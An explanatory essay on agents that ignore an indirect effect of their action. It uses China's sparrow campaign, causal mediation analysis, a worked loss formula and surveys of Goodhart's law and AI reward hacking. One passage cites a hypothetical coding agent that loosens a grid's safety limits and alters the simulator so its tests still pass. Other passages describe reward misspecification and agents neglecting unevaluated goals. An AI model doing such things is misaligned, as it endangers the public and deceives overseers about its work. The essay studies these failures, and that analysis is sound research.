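# When an agent does not know an indirect effect of its action: what goes wrong and what objective to give it

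## The problem: one action, two pathways, one of them unknown

An action can change an outcome directly, and it can also change it indirectly, through an intermediate variable (statisticians call this a mediator). An agent that doesn't know the indirect effect will usually choose the wrong amount of the action, even if it knows the direct effect perfectly and wants exactly the right outcome. The agent may be a person, an organisation, an animal or an AI system. Its designer is whoever sets its objective and bears the full result. Economists, statisticians, ecologists and AI researchers have all encountered this problem, mostly under different names.

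China's campaign against sparrows is a well-documented case. In 1955 farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain. Mao put sparrows on a list of four pests to eliminate, and in 1958 and 1959 state employees and volunteers killed roughly two billion of them. Sparrows do eat grain, but they raise their young largely on insects, including locusts and other pests of rice and wheat. Insects make up as much as 70–80% of a fledgling's diet.

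Lacking sparrow counts from the time, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, used habitat models to estimate which counties had suited sparrows best, and then compared harvests. Before the campaign, suitability had no relation to farm output. Afterwards, each standard deviation of extra suitability went with a further fall of 5.3% in rice yields and 8.7% in wheat yields. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and suffer less from insect pests, did better in the same counties, as one would expect if insects did the damage. The team estimates that the killing of sparrows accounts for 19.6% of the national fall in crop yields during the famine of 1959–61, and for nearly two million deaths. The campaign's logic was not irrational on its face, as the economics site VoxDev remarks, but it left out the sparrows' effect on the insects that eat crops.

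### Drawing the two pathways

The action *a* is killing sparrows, the value at stake *V* is the harvest, and the intermediate variable *M* is crop pests. Killing sparrows affects the harvest directly (*a* → *V*), because fewer birds eat less grain. It also affects the harvest indirectly (*a* → *M* → *V*), because fewer birds leave more insects alive to eat the crop. The campaign's planners considered only the direct effect.

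Such a drawing is called a causal diagram, or causal directed acyclic graph. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) introduces the method for economists. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X may change Y while all else stays fixed. The arrow implies nothing about the size or shape of the change. "Acyclic" means that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The diagram can still represent feedback if every variable is dated, as in birds this spring, insects this summer and birds next spring. *M* is a mediator, the term *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses for a variable downstream of the action and upstream of the outcome.

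Intervening differs from observing. Seeing few sparrows one year is evidence about whatever kept them away, perhaps a hard winter that may also have killed insects, but shooting the sparrows provides no evidence about the winter. We therefore write P(V | a) for the distribution of *V* in cases where *a* happened to take some value, and P(V | do(a)) for its distribution when somebody sets *a* to that value. To compute the second, we remove every arrow into *a*, fix *a* at that value, and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged, including the arrow from *a* to *M*. An agent whose diagram lacks *M* can follow this procedure correctly and still get the wrong answer.

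### Direct, indirect and total effects

Dividing an effect between pathways means comparing situations that cannot all happen. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) provides definitions for this division, using the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may alter how well the drug works. Here *a* is the drug, *M* is the aspirin and *V* is recovery.

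Let a₀ be the starting level of the action (no drug) and a₁ the new level. M(a₁) is the amount of aspirin a patient would take when on the drug. V(a₁, *m*) is the patient's recovery if they take the drug and exactly *m* of aspirin, and V(a₁) is their recovery if they take the drug and however much aspirin they naturally would. E is the average over patients.

The total effect compares taking the drug with not taking it when patients choose their own aspirin dose. A controlled direct effect makes the same comparison with everyone on one prescribed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect makes it with each patient on the dose he or she would have taken without the drug. For the natural indirect effect, nobody takes the drug, and the comparison is between the aspirin dose each patient would have taken with the drug and the dose he or she would have taken without it.

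One patient in Pearl's example takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for this patient only with aspirin. We also assume that aspirin alone does nothing, and we score recovery as 1.

| Effect of moving from a₀ to a₁ | In symbols | For this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[V(a₁)] − E[V(a₀)] | 1 |
| Controlled direct, at dose m | E[V(a₁, m)] − E[V(a₀, m)] | 1 with aspirin, 0 without |
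| Natural direct | E[V(a₁, M(a₀))] − E[V(a₀)] | 0 |
| Natural indirect | E[V(a₀, M(a₁))] − E[V(a₀)] | 0 |

The drug cures this patient, but the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero because the cure requires both the drug and aspirin.

This cannot happen in a linear model. Pearl proves that the total effect of going from a₀ to a₁ always equals the natural direct effect of that move minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse move, from a₁ back to a₀. In a linear model, the indirect effect of the reverse move is the negative of the forward one, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total. The same sum holds in a nonlinear model as long as the action and the intermediate variable do not interact, meaning that the effect of each on *V* does not depend on the level of the other. Ambuehl and colleagues are therefore a little too strict when they warn that it holds only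 in linear models.

One can also make the direct and indirect effects add up to the total by changing the definition of one of them. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) measures the indirect effect with the action already at its new level, as E[V(a₁)] − E[V(a₁, M(a₀))]. This and the natural direct effect add up to the total effect in every model. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) also gives the reverse split, which is equally exact. It measures the indirect effect with the action at its old level and the direct effect with *M* at its new level. For the patient above, the textbook's split attributes the whole cure to the aspirin pathway, while the reverse split attributes all of it to the drug's direct effect. Since both splits add up to the total, the sum can't be used to choose between them. Both also depend on "cross-world" quantities that nobody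 can observe directly, such as recovery on the drug with the amount of aspirin the patient would have taken without the drug.

The textbook's split is the natural one for describing an agent's ignorance, though. An agent that does not know of *M* in effect predicts V(a₁, M(a₀)), where the action changes and everything else stays the same. It expects the natural direct effect and misses the rest of the total effect, which is the indirect effect with the action at its new level. This missed part is the hidden effect. A doctor who had never thought about aspirin would expect the drug to do nothing for Pearl's patient, so the patient's whole recovery would be a hidden effect.

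### A running example

A small formula contains most of what follows from this:

V = b·a − a²/2 − k·a

The agent chooses *a*. Each unit of action brings a benefit *b*, minus a total penalty of a²/2, which grows faster as *a* increases. The benefit and the penalty make up the direct effect. Each unit of action also adds one unit to *M*, and each unit of *M* reduces *V* by *k*, which is the hidden effect. The formula is nonlinear in *a*, but *a* and *M* do not interact, so the direct and hidden effects add up to the total under any of the definitions above.

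The agent knows *b* but assumes *k* is 0, so it maximises b·a − a²/2. The gain from one more unit is b − a, which reaches zero at a = b. An agent that knew the total effect would stop where b − k − a reaches zero, at a = b − k. With b = 10 and k = 3, the ignorant agent chooses 10 when the best action is 7.

The hidden effect can also be a benefit. Pearl recalls an old example from philosophy in which a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which promote thrombosis. A doctor who knew only the direct effect would prescribe the pill too rarely. A beneficial hidden effect corresponds to a negative *k* in the formula. With *k* = −3, the informed agent's best action is 13, but the ignorant agent still chooses 10, which is too little.

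### Ignorance, indifference and underrating

An observer who sees an agent choose 10 cannot tell from that alone what has gone wrong. The agent may not know of the pathway, it may know of it but have an objective that leaves out the harm, or it may have heard of the harm and think it negligible.

Let k̂ be the harm per unit that the agent believes its action causes, and let w be the weight its objective gives to that harm, from 0 for none to 1 for full weight. The agent then chooses a = b − w·k̂. An ignorant agent (k̂ = 0, w = 1) and an indifferent one (k̂ = 3, w = 0) both choose 10. An agent that underrates the harm has w = 1 but a k̂ that is too small. With k̂ = 1 it chooses 9, and its choice approaches 10 as k̂ approaches 0.

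Now tell the agent the truth, so that k̂ becomes 3. Its choice becomes 10 − 3w. The agent that was ignorant and the agent that underrated the harm both move to 7. The indifferent agent stays at 10, because it has learned nothing that bears on what it is trying to achieve. Only a change to its objective will move it. (Changing the objective can help with an ignorant agent too, though it takes a different sort of change.)

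AI systems show both failures, and people often call both misbehaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers the wrong objective. Developers cannot train a model directly on what they want, so they train it on a proxy reward built from human ratings, other models' ratings or automatic checks. The reward is misspecified whenever the proxy ranks outputs differently from the true objective. If training has taught the model to pursue the proxy, explaining what the developers want may not help.

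*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) starts from the other failure, in which a coding agent writes and runs a database migration whose consequences cause harm one or two steps later. To avoid this, the agent needs a forward model, which predicts an action's consequences, including indirect ones, before the agent takes it. According to the paper, language-model agents mostly lack one. Building in causal structure is not guaranteed to fix this. The paper withdraws a result from its first version, in which a purpose-built causal model had learned a graph with no arrows in every run. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) had already argued that any model of a complex setting is inevitably incomplete to some degree, whether it is handwritten or learned.

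The sparrow campaign probably belongs between ignorance and underrating. Officials were not simply ignorant, because biologists had warned the government. Zhu Xi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reminded Mao that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import birds to replace them. But indifference does not fit either. Frank and colleagues found that the state raised its grain quotas in the counties best suited to sparrows, which makes sense if officials sincerely expected bigger harvests there. In November 1959, with insects spreading, the Academy sent Mao a report with detailed figures on what sparrows eat, and by March 1960 he had called off the killing. Information did work eventually, but the earlier warnings had not been enough, because an agent also has to believe what it is told.

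### Where this sits among accounts of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart's original point, made in 1975 about British monetary policy, was that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. In the running example, the measure is the agent's own forecast, b·a − a²/2, which it maximises. The forecast exceeds the true value by k·a, so the error grows as the agent increases a. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines the same difference, between true and proxy reward, as a "proxy gap". The gap in the running example has a different origin, however, because the agent has the right objective but its diagram is missing an arrow.

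*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. In the regressional variant, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for noise in the score. In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. The adversarial variant involves other agents with their own goals. In the causal variant, which comes closest to the hidden pathway, the decision-maker's own intervention changes the relationship. The paper's example is a planner who places windmills using a model of wind speed and forgets that windmills slow the wind. As in the two-pathway diagram, adding windmills increases power directly and reduces it indirectly by slowing the wind.

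Manheim and Garrabrant add that causal Goodhart effects require no misunderstanding, since building invalidates the old measurements whether or not the planner foresaw it. They are right about the measurements, but a planner who wanted only power and foresaw the effect would build fewer windmills, so the overbuilding does require ignorance. In their "ignored intermediary" category, which is a different problem despite its name, the decision-maker assumes the goal and metric are directly linked when a variable between them adds noise. The damage there comes from selecting on a noisier metric, without any intervention.

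Other writers analyze Goodhart's law by starting with a causal diagram and asking how the proxy relates to the target. The proxy may cause the target, result from it, share a cause with it, or be unconnected to it. Money is one cause of happiness, but someone who pursues only money may lose free time and friendships, which are also causes. Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong about work at the research group Convergence Analysis, builds on these diagrams and sorts errors by which part of the diagram the agent has wrong. The agent can be wrong about which variables and arrows exist (errors of structure), how strongly and in what shape one variable depends on another (errors of function), or the chance component in each variable (errors of randomness).

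In this scheme, a missing pathway is an error of structure, and underrating a known pathway is an error of function. Indifference does not fit the scheme as well, because Mateusz traces every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of causal relationships, and an indifferent agent may misunderstand nothing. If there is a mistake, it is the designer's. An agent must have the structure right before it can get the function right. An agent that believes k = 1 can revise that figure as harvests come in, but one with no *M* in its diagram has no k to revise and will tend to blame a bad harvest on the weather.

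## How to calculate the error

In the running example, an agent that does not know of the intermediate variable chooses a = b, while an informed agent would choose a = b − k. To find how much the mistake lowers V, we put both actions into the true formula, V = b·a − a²/2 − k·a.

1. At the agent's choice, V = b² − b²/2 − k·b = b²/2 − k·b.
2. At the informed best action, V = (b − k)²/2 = b²/2 − k·b + k²/2.
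3. The difference, which is the loss, is k²/2.

The agent goes k units too far. The loss from the first extra unit is almost zero, because the curve is flat at its peak, and the loss from the last is nearly k. The loss averages k/2 per unit, so the total over k units is k²/2.

The loss from ignoring a hidden effect grows with the square of its size. A hidden harm of 1 per unit causes a loss of 0.5, and a harm of 6 causes a loss of 18. For the same reason, even a rough estimate of the harm reduces the loss a lot. An agent that believes the harm is k̂ chooses b − k̂, and the loss is (k − k̂)²/2. When k is 3, guessing 2 instead of 0 cuts the loss from 4.5 to 0.5.

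With b = 10, the agent always chooses 10 and always forecasts a result of 50:

| Hidden harm per unit, k | Agent's actual result | Informed best action | Best possible result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (a benefit) | 80 | 13 | 84.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 24.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | −10 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 12 | −70 | −2 | 2 | 72 |

When the hidden effect is a benefit, the agent does too little. It loses as much as it would from a harm of the same size, but the loss is harder to notice. If the forecast was 50 and the result is 80, the action looks like a success, so people are unlikely to check whether the result could have been 4.5 higher.

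### When doing nothing would have been better

Doing nothing gives V = 0, so at k = 6 the agent would have done better not to act. Its result, b²/2 − k·b, is negative whenever k exceeds b/2 (for positive b). The agent acts until one more unit brings no direct gain. The first unit gains about b and the last gains nothing, so the average direct gain is b/2 per unit. If the hidden harm per unit is larger than that, the action does more harm than good.

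Neth (2026) names the two comparisons in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical analysis of simplified measures of value. "Ideal proxy loss" is how far the result falls short of the best possible one, and "actual proxy loss" is how far it falls short of the status quo. At k = 3, the ideal loss is 4.5 and the actual loss is −20, so the agent still improved things by 20. At k = 6, the ideal loss is 18 and the actual loss is 10, so the agent made things worse by 10.

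An action that gives a bad result can still be worth taking in a smaller amount, as it is here for k between 5 and 10. Banning the action after seeing the −10 would avoid that loss but give up the 8 that four units would have brought.

When k exceeds b, b − k is negative and even the first unit does more harm than good. The agent then acts in the wrong direction as well as by the wrong amount. At k = 12 the best action is −2, which in the sparrow case would mean breeding sparrows instead of killing them. If the opposite action is impossible, the best choice is 0 and the loss is 70 instead of 72.

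### Other payoff curves

The term a²/2 makes the slope of V fall by exactly 1 with each extra unit of action. The rate at which the slope falls is the curvature, *c*. For other smooth curves with a single peak, the loss is approximately

k²/(2c),

where k is now the hidden harm from one more unit at the level the agent chose. The agent stops where the direct effect has a slope of zero, so the true slope there is −k. Moving back towards the best action raises the slope by c per unit, and it reaches zero after k/c units. The average slope along the way is k/2 in size, which gives (k/c)·(k/2).

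A flatter curve therefore increases the loss from ignorance. If the penalty in the running example were a²/4, the curvature would be 1/2. With b = 10 and k = 3, the agent would choose 20 when the best action is 14, and it would lose 9 instead of 4.5. When returns diminish strongly, an ignorant agent stops early. The threshold is still b/2, however, because the average direct gain is still b/2.

The formula is exact if the curvature is constant between the agent's action and the best one. If the curvature varies, the true loss lies between the losses the formula gives for the highest and lowest curvature in that range. So the approximation is good when curvature changes little over a distance of k/c. It can fail badly if V has a second peak or a sudden bend, or if the best action lies at the edge of what is possible.

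The formula uses the curvature of V, which differs from the curvature of the agent's forecast if the hidden harm accelerates. For example, if the total hidden harm is a²/4 instead of k·a, one more unit at a = 10 does 5 of harm. Using the forecast's curvature of 1 would give a loss of 12.5, but V has a curvature of 1.5, so the true loss is about 8.3.

### A harm that begins at a threshold

Now suppose the action does no hidden harm up to a = 8, and 20 per unit after that. The agent still chooses 10. Its direct gain is 50 and the last two units do 40 of hidden harm, so its net gain is 10. It would have gained 48 if it had stopped at 8.

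The agent could have tested every level up to 8 and found its forecast exactly right each time. At 5, for instance, it would forecast 37.5 and get 37.5. It would get the same results if there were no hidden effect. The curvature formula also gives the wrong loss. The true loss is 38, but the formula gives 0 if the harm is measured below the threshold and 200 if it is measured at a = 10.

The damage depends on how far the agent can go. An agent that can't go beyond 8 loses nothing by not knowing the indirect effect. If the limit rises to 9, the agent goes to 9, forecasts 49.5 and gets 29.5. If it rises to 10, the agent forecasts 50 and gets 10. Raising the limit from 8 to 10 therefore raises the forecast by 2 but lowers the actual result by 38. A wider range of actions tends to increase the damage in this way, because the agent moves into the new range even for a slightly better forecast,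 and its good record comes entirely from the old range.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that know their environment well but have a flawed objective. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An incompetent agent can do little damage, since it would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable agent rewarded for reducing outages could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the software still passed its tests.

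They compare such an agent with the best policy anyone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. They prove that, under their conditions, a fully capable agent falls below a safety threshold set no higher than that baseline, unless its objective carries an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. They also prove that even a little information can produce a result above the baseline if something limits the agent's capability by the right amount, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The running example shows the same pattern at k = 6, where an agent that can't act gets 0, one limited to 4 gets 8, and one without limits gets −10.

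The first of these results makes the strong assumption that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption only by sorting outcomes into groups, with equal values inside a group and unrelated values between groups. In real preferences, similar outcomes tend to have similar values, so the paper's bound probably overstates how much a designer must specify.

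### Objectives that leave out something of value

The best-known theorem in this area concerns a gap in the agent's objective rather than in its knowledge. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes a world by a list of attributes that the designer values. On a content platform, these might be advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer wants more of each, but they all draw on shared resources, such as users' attention. Once those resources are fully in use, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

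The agent's objective includes only some of the attributes and increases with each one it includes. The agent gradually raises the objective as far as the resources allow. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. To see why, suppose community well-being is omitted, revenue is included, and community well-being is still above its floor. The agent could then lower community well-being slightly, put the freed resources into revenue, and score higher, so it has not yet reached the maximum.

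That need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad, meaning that for any level of utility *u*, however low, the designer's utility ends at or below *u* if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of this kind if and only if the problem is compact. A problem is compact if, ignoring the floors, the states that the resources permit and that the designer rates at *u* or better form a closed and bounded set for every *u*. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*.

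Diminishing returns are one way to meet the compactness condition. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. Compactness holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows. This result assumes that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that every attribute always uses resources at some minimum rate.

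The proof uses the same small exchange as before:

1. Take all the permitted states that the designer rates at *u* or better. Compactness guarantees that one of them scores highest on the agent's objective.
2. From that state, take a little from an unmentioned attribute and give it to a mentioned one. This is possible if the floor is low enough, and the agent's score rises.
3. The agent's maximum therefore lies above the score of every state rated *u* or better. An agent that gets close enough to its maximum must have left all of those states behind.

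For the content platform, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let utility be the sum of the four attributes and require their squares to sum to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, totalling 20. An agent that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, totalling about 14.1. In their simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever pair of attributes the objective mentions. The fall is limited in this example because the constraint uses squares, so pushing diversity below zero would consume resources instead of freeing them. Losses can be unlimited only if an attribute can keep falling and keep freeing resources as it does.

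### What carries over to a missing pathway

The failure follows the same pattern here. At k = 3, true value rises until a = 7 and then falls, while the agent's forecast keeps rising until a = 10. In both problems, the early gains are real, but the later ones come with a loss in something the agent's calculation leaves out.

The theorem's agent gains by running down whatever its objective omits, so it will look for ways to do so, whereas an ignorant agent does damage only as a by-product. Suppose the sparrow campaign's officials could have moved money from insecticide to sparrow traps. Officials whose objective left out insect damage would have moved all of it. Officials who merely didn't know that sparrows eat insects would have had a reason to keep spraying, because they would still have wanted to protect the crop from insects.

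For this reason, the prediction that omitted things end at their floor doesn't apply here. The ignorant agent stops when the direct gains run out, so for a given k its loss is k²/2 however long it optimises. The need for shared resources doesn't apply either, because killing sparrows increases the number of insects even if money and labour are unlimited. The theorem also covers only omissions that compete with what the agent pursues, so it doesn't cover hidden benefits like the one at k = −3.

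### Later additions and disputes

Neth accepts the result about floors but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. It is too weak because the floors may be high enough to prevent any harm. Suppose two features, x and y, have true utility x + y, and resources allow 2ˣ + 2ʸ up to 20. An agent that maximises x alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of about 4.25. That's a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a gain if it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. Compactness holds in both cases. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although optimising the wrong thing can still do harm under such a function.

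Neth replaces it with two conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor, so the agent's final state can't be one of the best. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned feature is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's, so the agent's final state is worse than the starting point. The running example has a close counterpart to each condition. Any k other than 0 makes the result worse than the best one, but only a k above b/2 makes it worse than doing nothing.

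Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the result about floors already establishes where the agent ends up. But a designer can at least try to assess it by asking whether any gain elsewhere would make up for losing this feature entirely, whereas there is no question a designer could ask about a real case to assess Compactness.

An agent may also neglect the omitted attributes only partly. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model, in which workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. In the adapted version, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among aspects of quality, guided partly by its evaluation and partly by the designer's real goal. It puts too little effort into the aspects that the evaluation misses, though it may still put in some.

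Wang and Huang expect such gaps to widen as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds at least one new thing that can go wrong. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who could run only five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The argument depends on how many pairs interact, and it assumes the developer cannot find checks that cover many pairs at once.

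An agent can cause harm even when its objective leaves nothing out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that value everything the designer values but trade those things off at the wrong rates. In some states, no attribute can be improved without worsening another. If the designer rates even one of these states very low, some objective that includes every attribute will lead the agent there. For example, a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely.

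The theorem by Cross and colleagues puts no limit on how wrong the rate of exchange may be, so it doesn't show that a slight error is dangerous. Another of their results comes closer to showing this. For any continuous measure of value on a bounded, continuous world, they construct an objective that matches it almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst possible state. A sufficiently powerful optimiser ends up at the spike. The threshold case is a milder version, in which the forecast is perfect up to 8 and wrong only in the last fifth of the range. They prove that such objectives exist but say they have not shown them to be likely.

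A small error can also cause a large loss when an agent chooses between whole strategies instead of adjusting an amount. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final goal with a large reward, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective credits the intermediate goal with one-twentieth of the final reward, the agent does best by staying there and collecting that credit repeatedly. The k²/2 formula would underestimate this loss because it applies only where a small error leads to a small change in action.

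Whether optimising a flawed measure does harm depends on how its error is distributed and how that error relates to the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat the measure as the true goal plus an error, and study the goal in cases where the measure is very high. If both the goal and the error follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the measure. With a goal variance of 4, an error variance of 1 and no correlation, the goal rises by 0.8 for each extra unit of the measure. In another example, extreme errors are common and the largest tend to occur where the goal is lowest, so pushing the measure up drives the goal down to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also finds that optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values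 of the goal.

When a forecast leaves out a pathway, its error, k·a, grows with the action, so correlation between the error and the goal matters especially. In the bell-curve case, each unit increase in the measure changes the goal, on average, by the goal's variance plus its covariance with the error, divided by the measure's variance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps this figure positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the goal falls by an average of 0.25 for each unit that the measure rises, so the option with the best forecast is probably worse than average.

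## When better knowledge of the direct effect makes the result worse

The calculations so far assumed that the agent knows b, the direct benefit of a unit of action. Usually b varies from one situation to the next, and the agent has to learn it. Better information about b often improves the result, but an agent that ignores the hidden harm k can do worse with that information than without it.

Suppose b is 4 or 16, with equal probability. An agent that can't tell which it is chooses the average, 10, every time. An agent that knows b chooses that value. If k is always 3, the uninformed agent averages 20. The informed agent gets −4 when b is 4 and 80 when b is 16, for an average of 38, so knowing b raises the average by 18.

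If the hidden harm instead rises with the benefit, so that k = 0.8b, the uninformed agent averages −30 and the informed agent averages −40.8. When b is 4, the information helps because the agent cuts back, and its result improves from −42 to −4.8. When b is 16, the agent does more, and its result drops from −18 to −76.8. The informed agent does worse on average because it acts most where each unit of action does the most hidden harm.

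### The covariance condition

Let E stand for the average over situations.

1. Without information, the agent chooses E[b], and the average result is E[b]²/2 − E[k]·E[b].
2. With perfect knowledge of b, it chooses b, and the average result is E[b²]/2 − E[k·b].
3. Subtracting the first from the second gives the change that the information causes:

Var(b)/2 − Cov(k, b)

The variance Var(b) is the average squared distance of b from its mean. The covariance Cov(k, b) is positive when k tends to be high in the same situations as b. In the example, the variance is 36. With k fixed at 3, the covariance is 0, so the information adds 18. With k = 0.8b, the covariance is 28.8, so the information subtracts 10.8.

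Information therefore makes the result worse when the covariance of k and b is more than half the variance of b. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of the straight line that best fits k against b, so information makes the result worse when that line rises by more than half a unit of k for each unit of b.

The half comes from the shape of the payoff curve. The informed agent moves from 10 to the right level for b, which adds six units of action when b is 16 and removes six when b is 4. Either move gains 6²/2 = 18 in direct value. If k is constant, the hidden harm added in one situation equals the hidden harm avoided in the other. With k = 0.8b, the agent adds 76.8 of hidden harm when b is 16 and avoids only 19.2 when b is 4, so hidden harm rises by 28.8 on average.

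The average size of k doesn't matter:

| Hidden harm per unit, k | k when b is 4 | k when b is 16 | Result without knowing b | Result knowing b | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 38 | +18 |
| 0.5b | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8b | 3.2 | 12.8 | −30 | −40.8 | −10.8 |
| 0.8b − 5 | −1.8 | 7.8 | 20 | 9.2 | −10.8 |

The top and bottom rows have the same average harm, 3, and the same result without information. They differ only in the slope, which changes a gain of 18 into a loss of 10.8. A designer who has no idea how large k is may still have a reasonable view on whether it rises with b.

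The agent can't detect any of this. It forecasts that learning b will raise the average result from 50 to 68 in every row, so it would give up as much as 18 to learn b, even though learning b leaves its designer 10.8 worse off.

Imperfect information has a smaller effect in the same direction, as long as k is linear in b. If the agent gets a signal that is right three times in four, it chooses 7 or 13. The variance of its choices is then 9, and with k = 0.8b the signal makes the result worse by 2.7. Both figures are a quarter of those for exact information, 36 and 10.8. If k is not linear in b, rough information can help while exact information hurts.

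Often b and k rise together, because the direct and hidden effects depend on the same thing. Where there are more sparrows, killing them saves more grain but also spares more insects. Yields fell furthest in the Chinese counties best suited to sparrows, so a more accurate map of where sparrows lived would probably have made the campaign more destructive. But k can also fall as b rises, in which case the covariance is negative and the information is worth more than the agent thinks.

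### Why Blackwell's theorem gives no protection

A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell appears to rule out better knowledge making the result worse. In 1951 and 1953, Blackwell compared sources of information, which he called experiments. One experiment is a garbling of another if we could produce its results by adding random noise to the other's. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the theorem in its modern form: one experiment is a garbling of another if and only if every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with the ungarbled one, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever is at stake. A Bayesian here is someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and then takes the best action given those beliefs. Better data can't make a Bayesian worse off on average, because they could always add the noise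 back.

The agent in the running example updates its beliefs about b by Bayes' rule. The theorem holds for its forecast, which rises from 50 to 68, but not for V, because the agent's action is best only according to a model that omits k.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies experiments where someone else acts on the data by a fixed rule, such as a regulator who applies a set statistical test. For a rule that depends only on what a Bayesian would believe after seeing the data, the paper plots the expected loss against that belief. More informative data never hurt if and only if the curve is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. For value instead of loss, the curve must be convex, so the line never passes below it.

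This gives the same answer as the covariance condition. Let p be the probability that b is 16. With k = 0.8b, the average result is −4.8 at p = 0, −30 at p = 1/2 and −76.8 at p = 1. At p = 1/2, learning b changes the average result from −30 to −40.8, the average of the two ends. The straight line between the ends passes below the curve there, so the information hurts. With k = 3, the three values are −4, 20 and 80. The ends average 38, which is more than 20, so the information helps.

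Iqbal and Rainforth also split the expected loss into the loss that would remain under the best possible use of the data and the extra loss caused by the rule. With k = 0.8b, an agent that took k into account would average 2 without knowing b and 2.72 knowing it. The ignorant agent falls short of these averages by 32 and 43.52. Learning b therefore raises the average achievable with good use of the data by 0.72, but increases the ignorant agent's shortfall by 11.52. Iqbal and Rainforth point out that it can then be rational to prefer less informative data if one can't change the rule.

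*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) describes a similar failure in agents that draw the wrong conclusion from evidence. In one example, an agent can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or take a gamble that yields 20 in a good state and −30 in a bad one. The gamble is worth taking only if the good state is more than 60% likely. The agent starts with an estimate of 50% and does nothing. Then it gets a signal that should sometimes lower its estimate to 0 and otherwise raise it to 56%. An agent that overreacts raises it to 62.5% instead and takes the gamble, which lowers its average payoff by about 1.7 compared with having no signal.

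Underreacting is safer than overreacting, because an agent whose beliefs move only part of the way towards the right answer never does worse with a signal than with none. But it can do worse with a detailed signal than with a rough one. When the beliefs of Whitmeyer's underreacting agent move halfway, a signal that should leave its belief at 0 or 75% leads it to the right choices, for an average payoff of 5. A finer signal that splits the 75% into 62.5% and 87.5% lowers the average to about 4.6, because the agent wrongly refuses the gamble when its belief should be 62.5%.

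Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort the correct belief in a fixed way, only Bayes' rule ensures that more information never hurts and sometimes helps. The result concerns whether there is any decision in which information hurts, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The covariance condition is more useful for a particular case.

The value of information can also be negative for an agent that has correct beliefs about every event it is aware of. In *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015), the agent understands its actions and payoffs but is unaware of some possibilities, which can lead it to misread evidence. This is a milder kind of ignorance than in the running example, where the agent with no M in its diagram is also wrong about payoffs.

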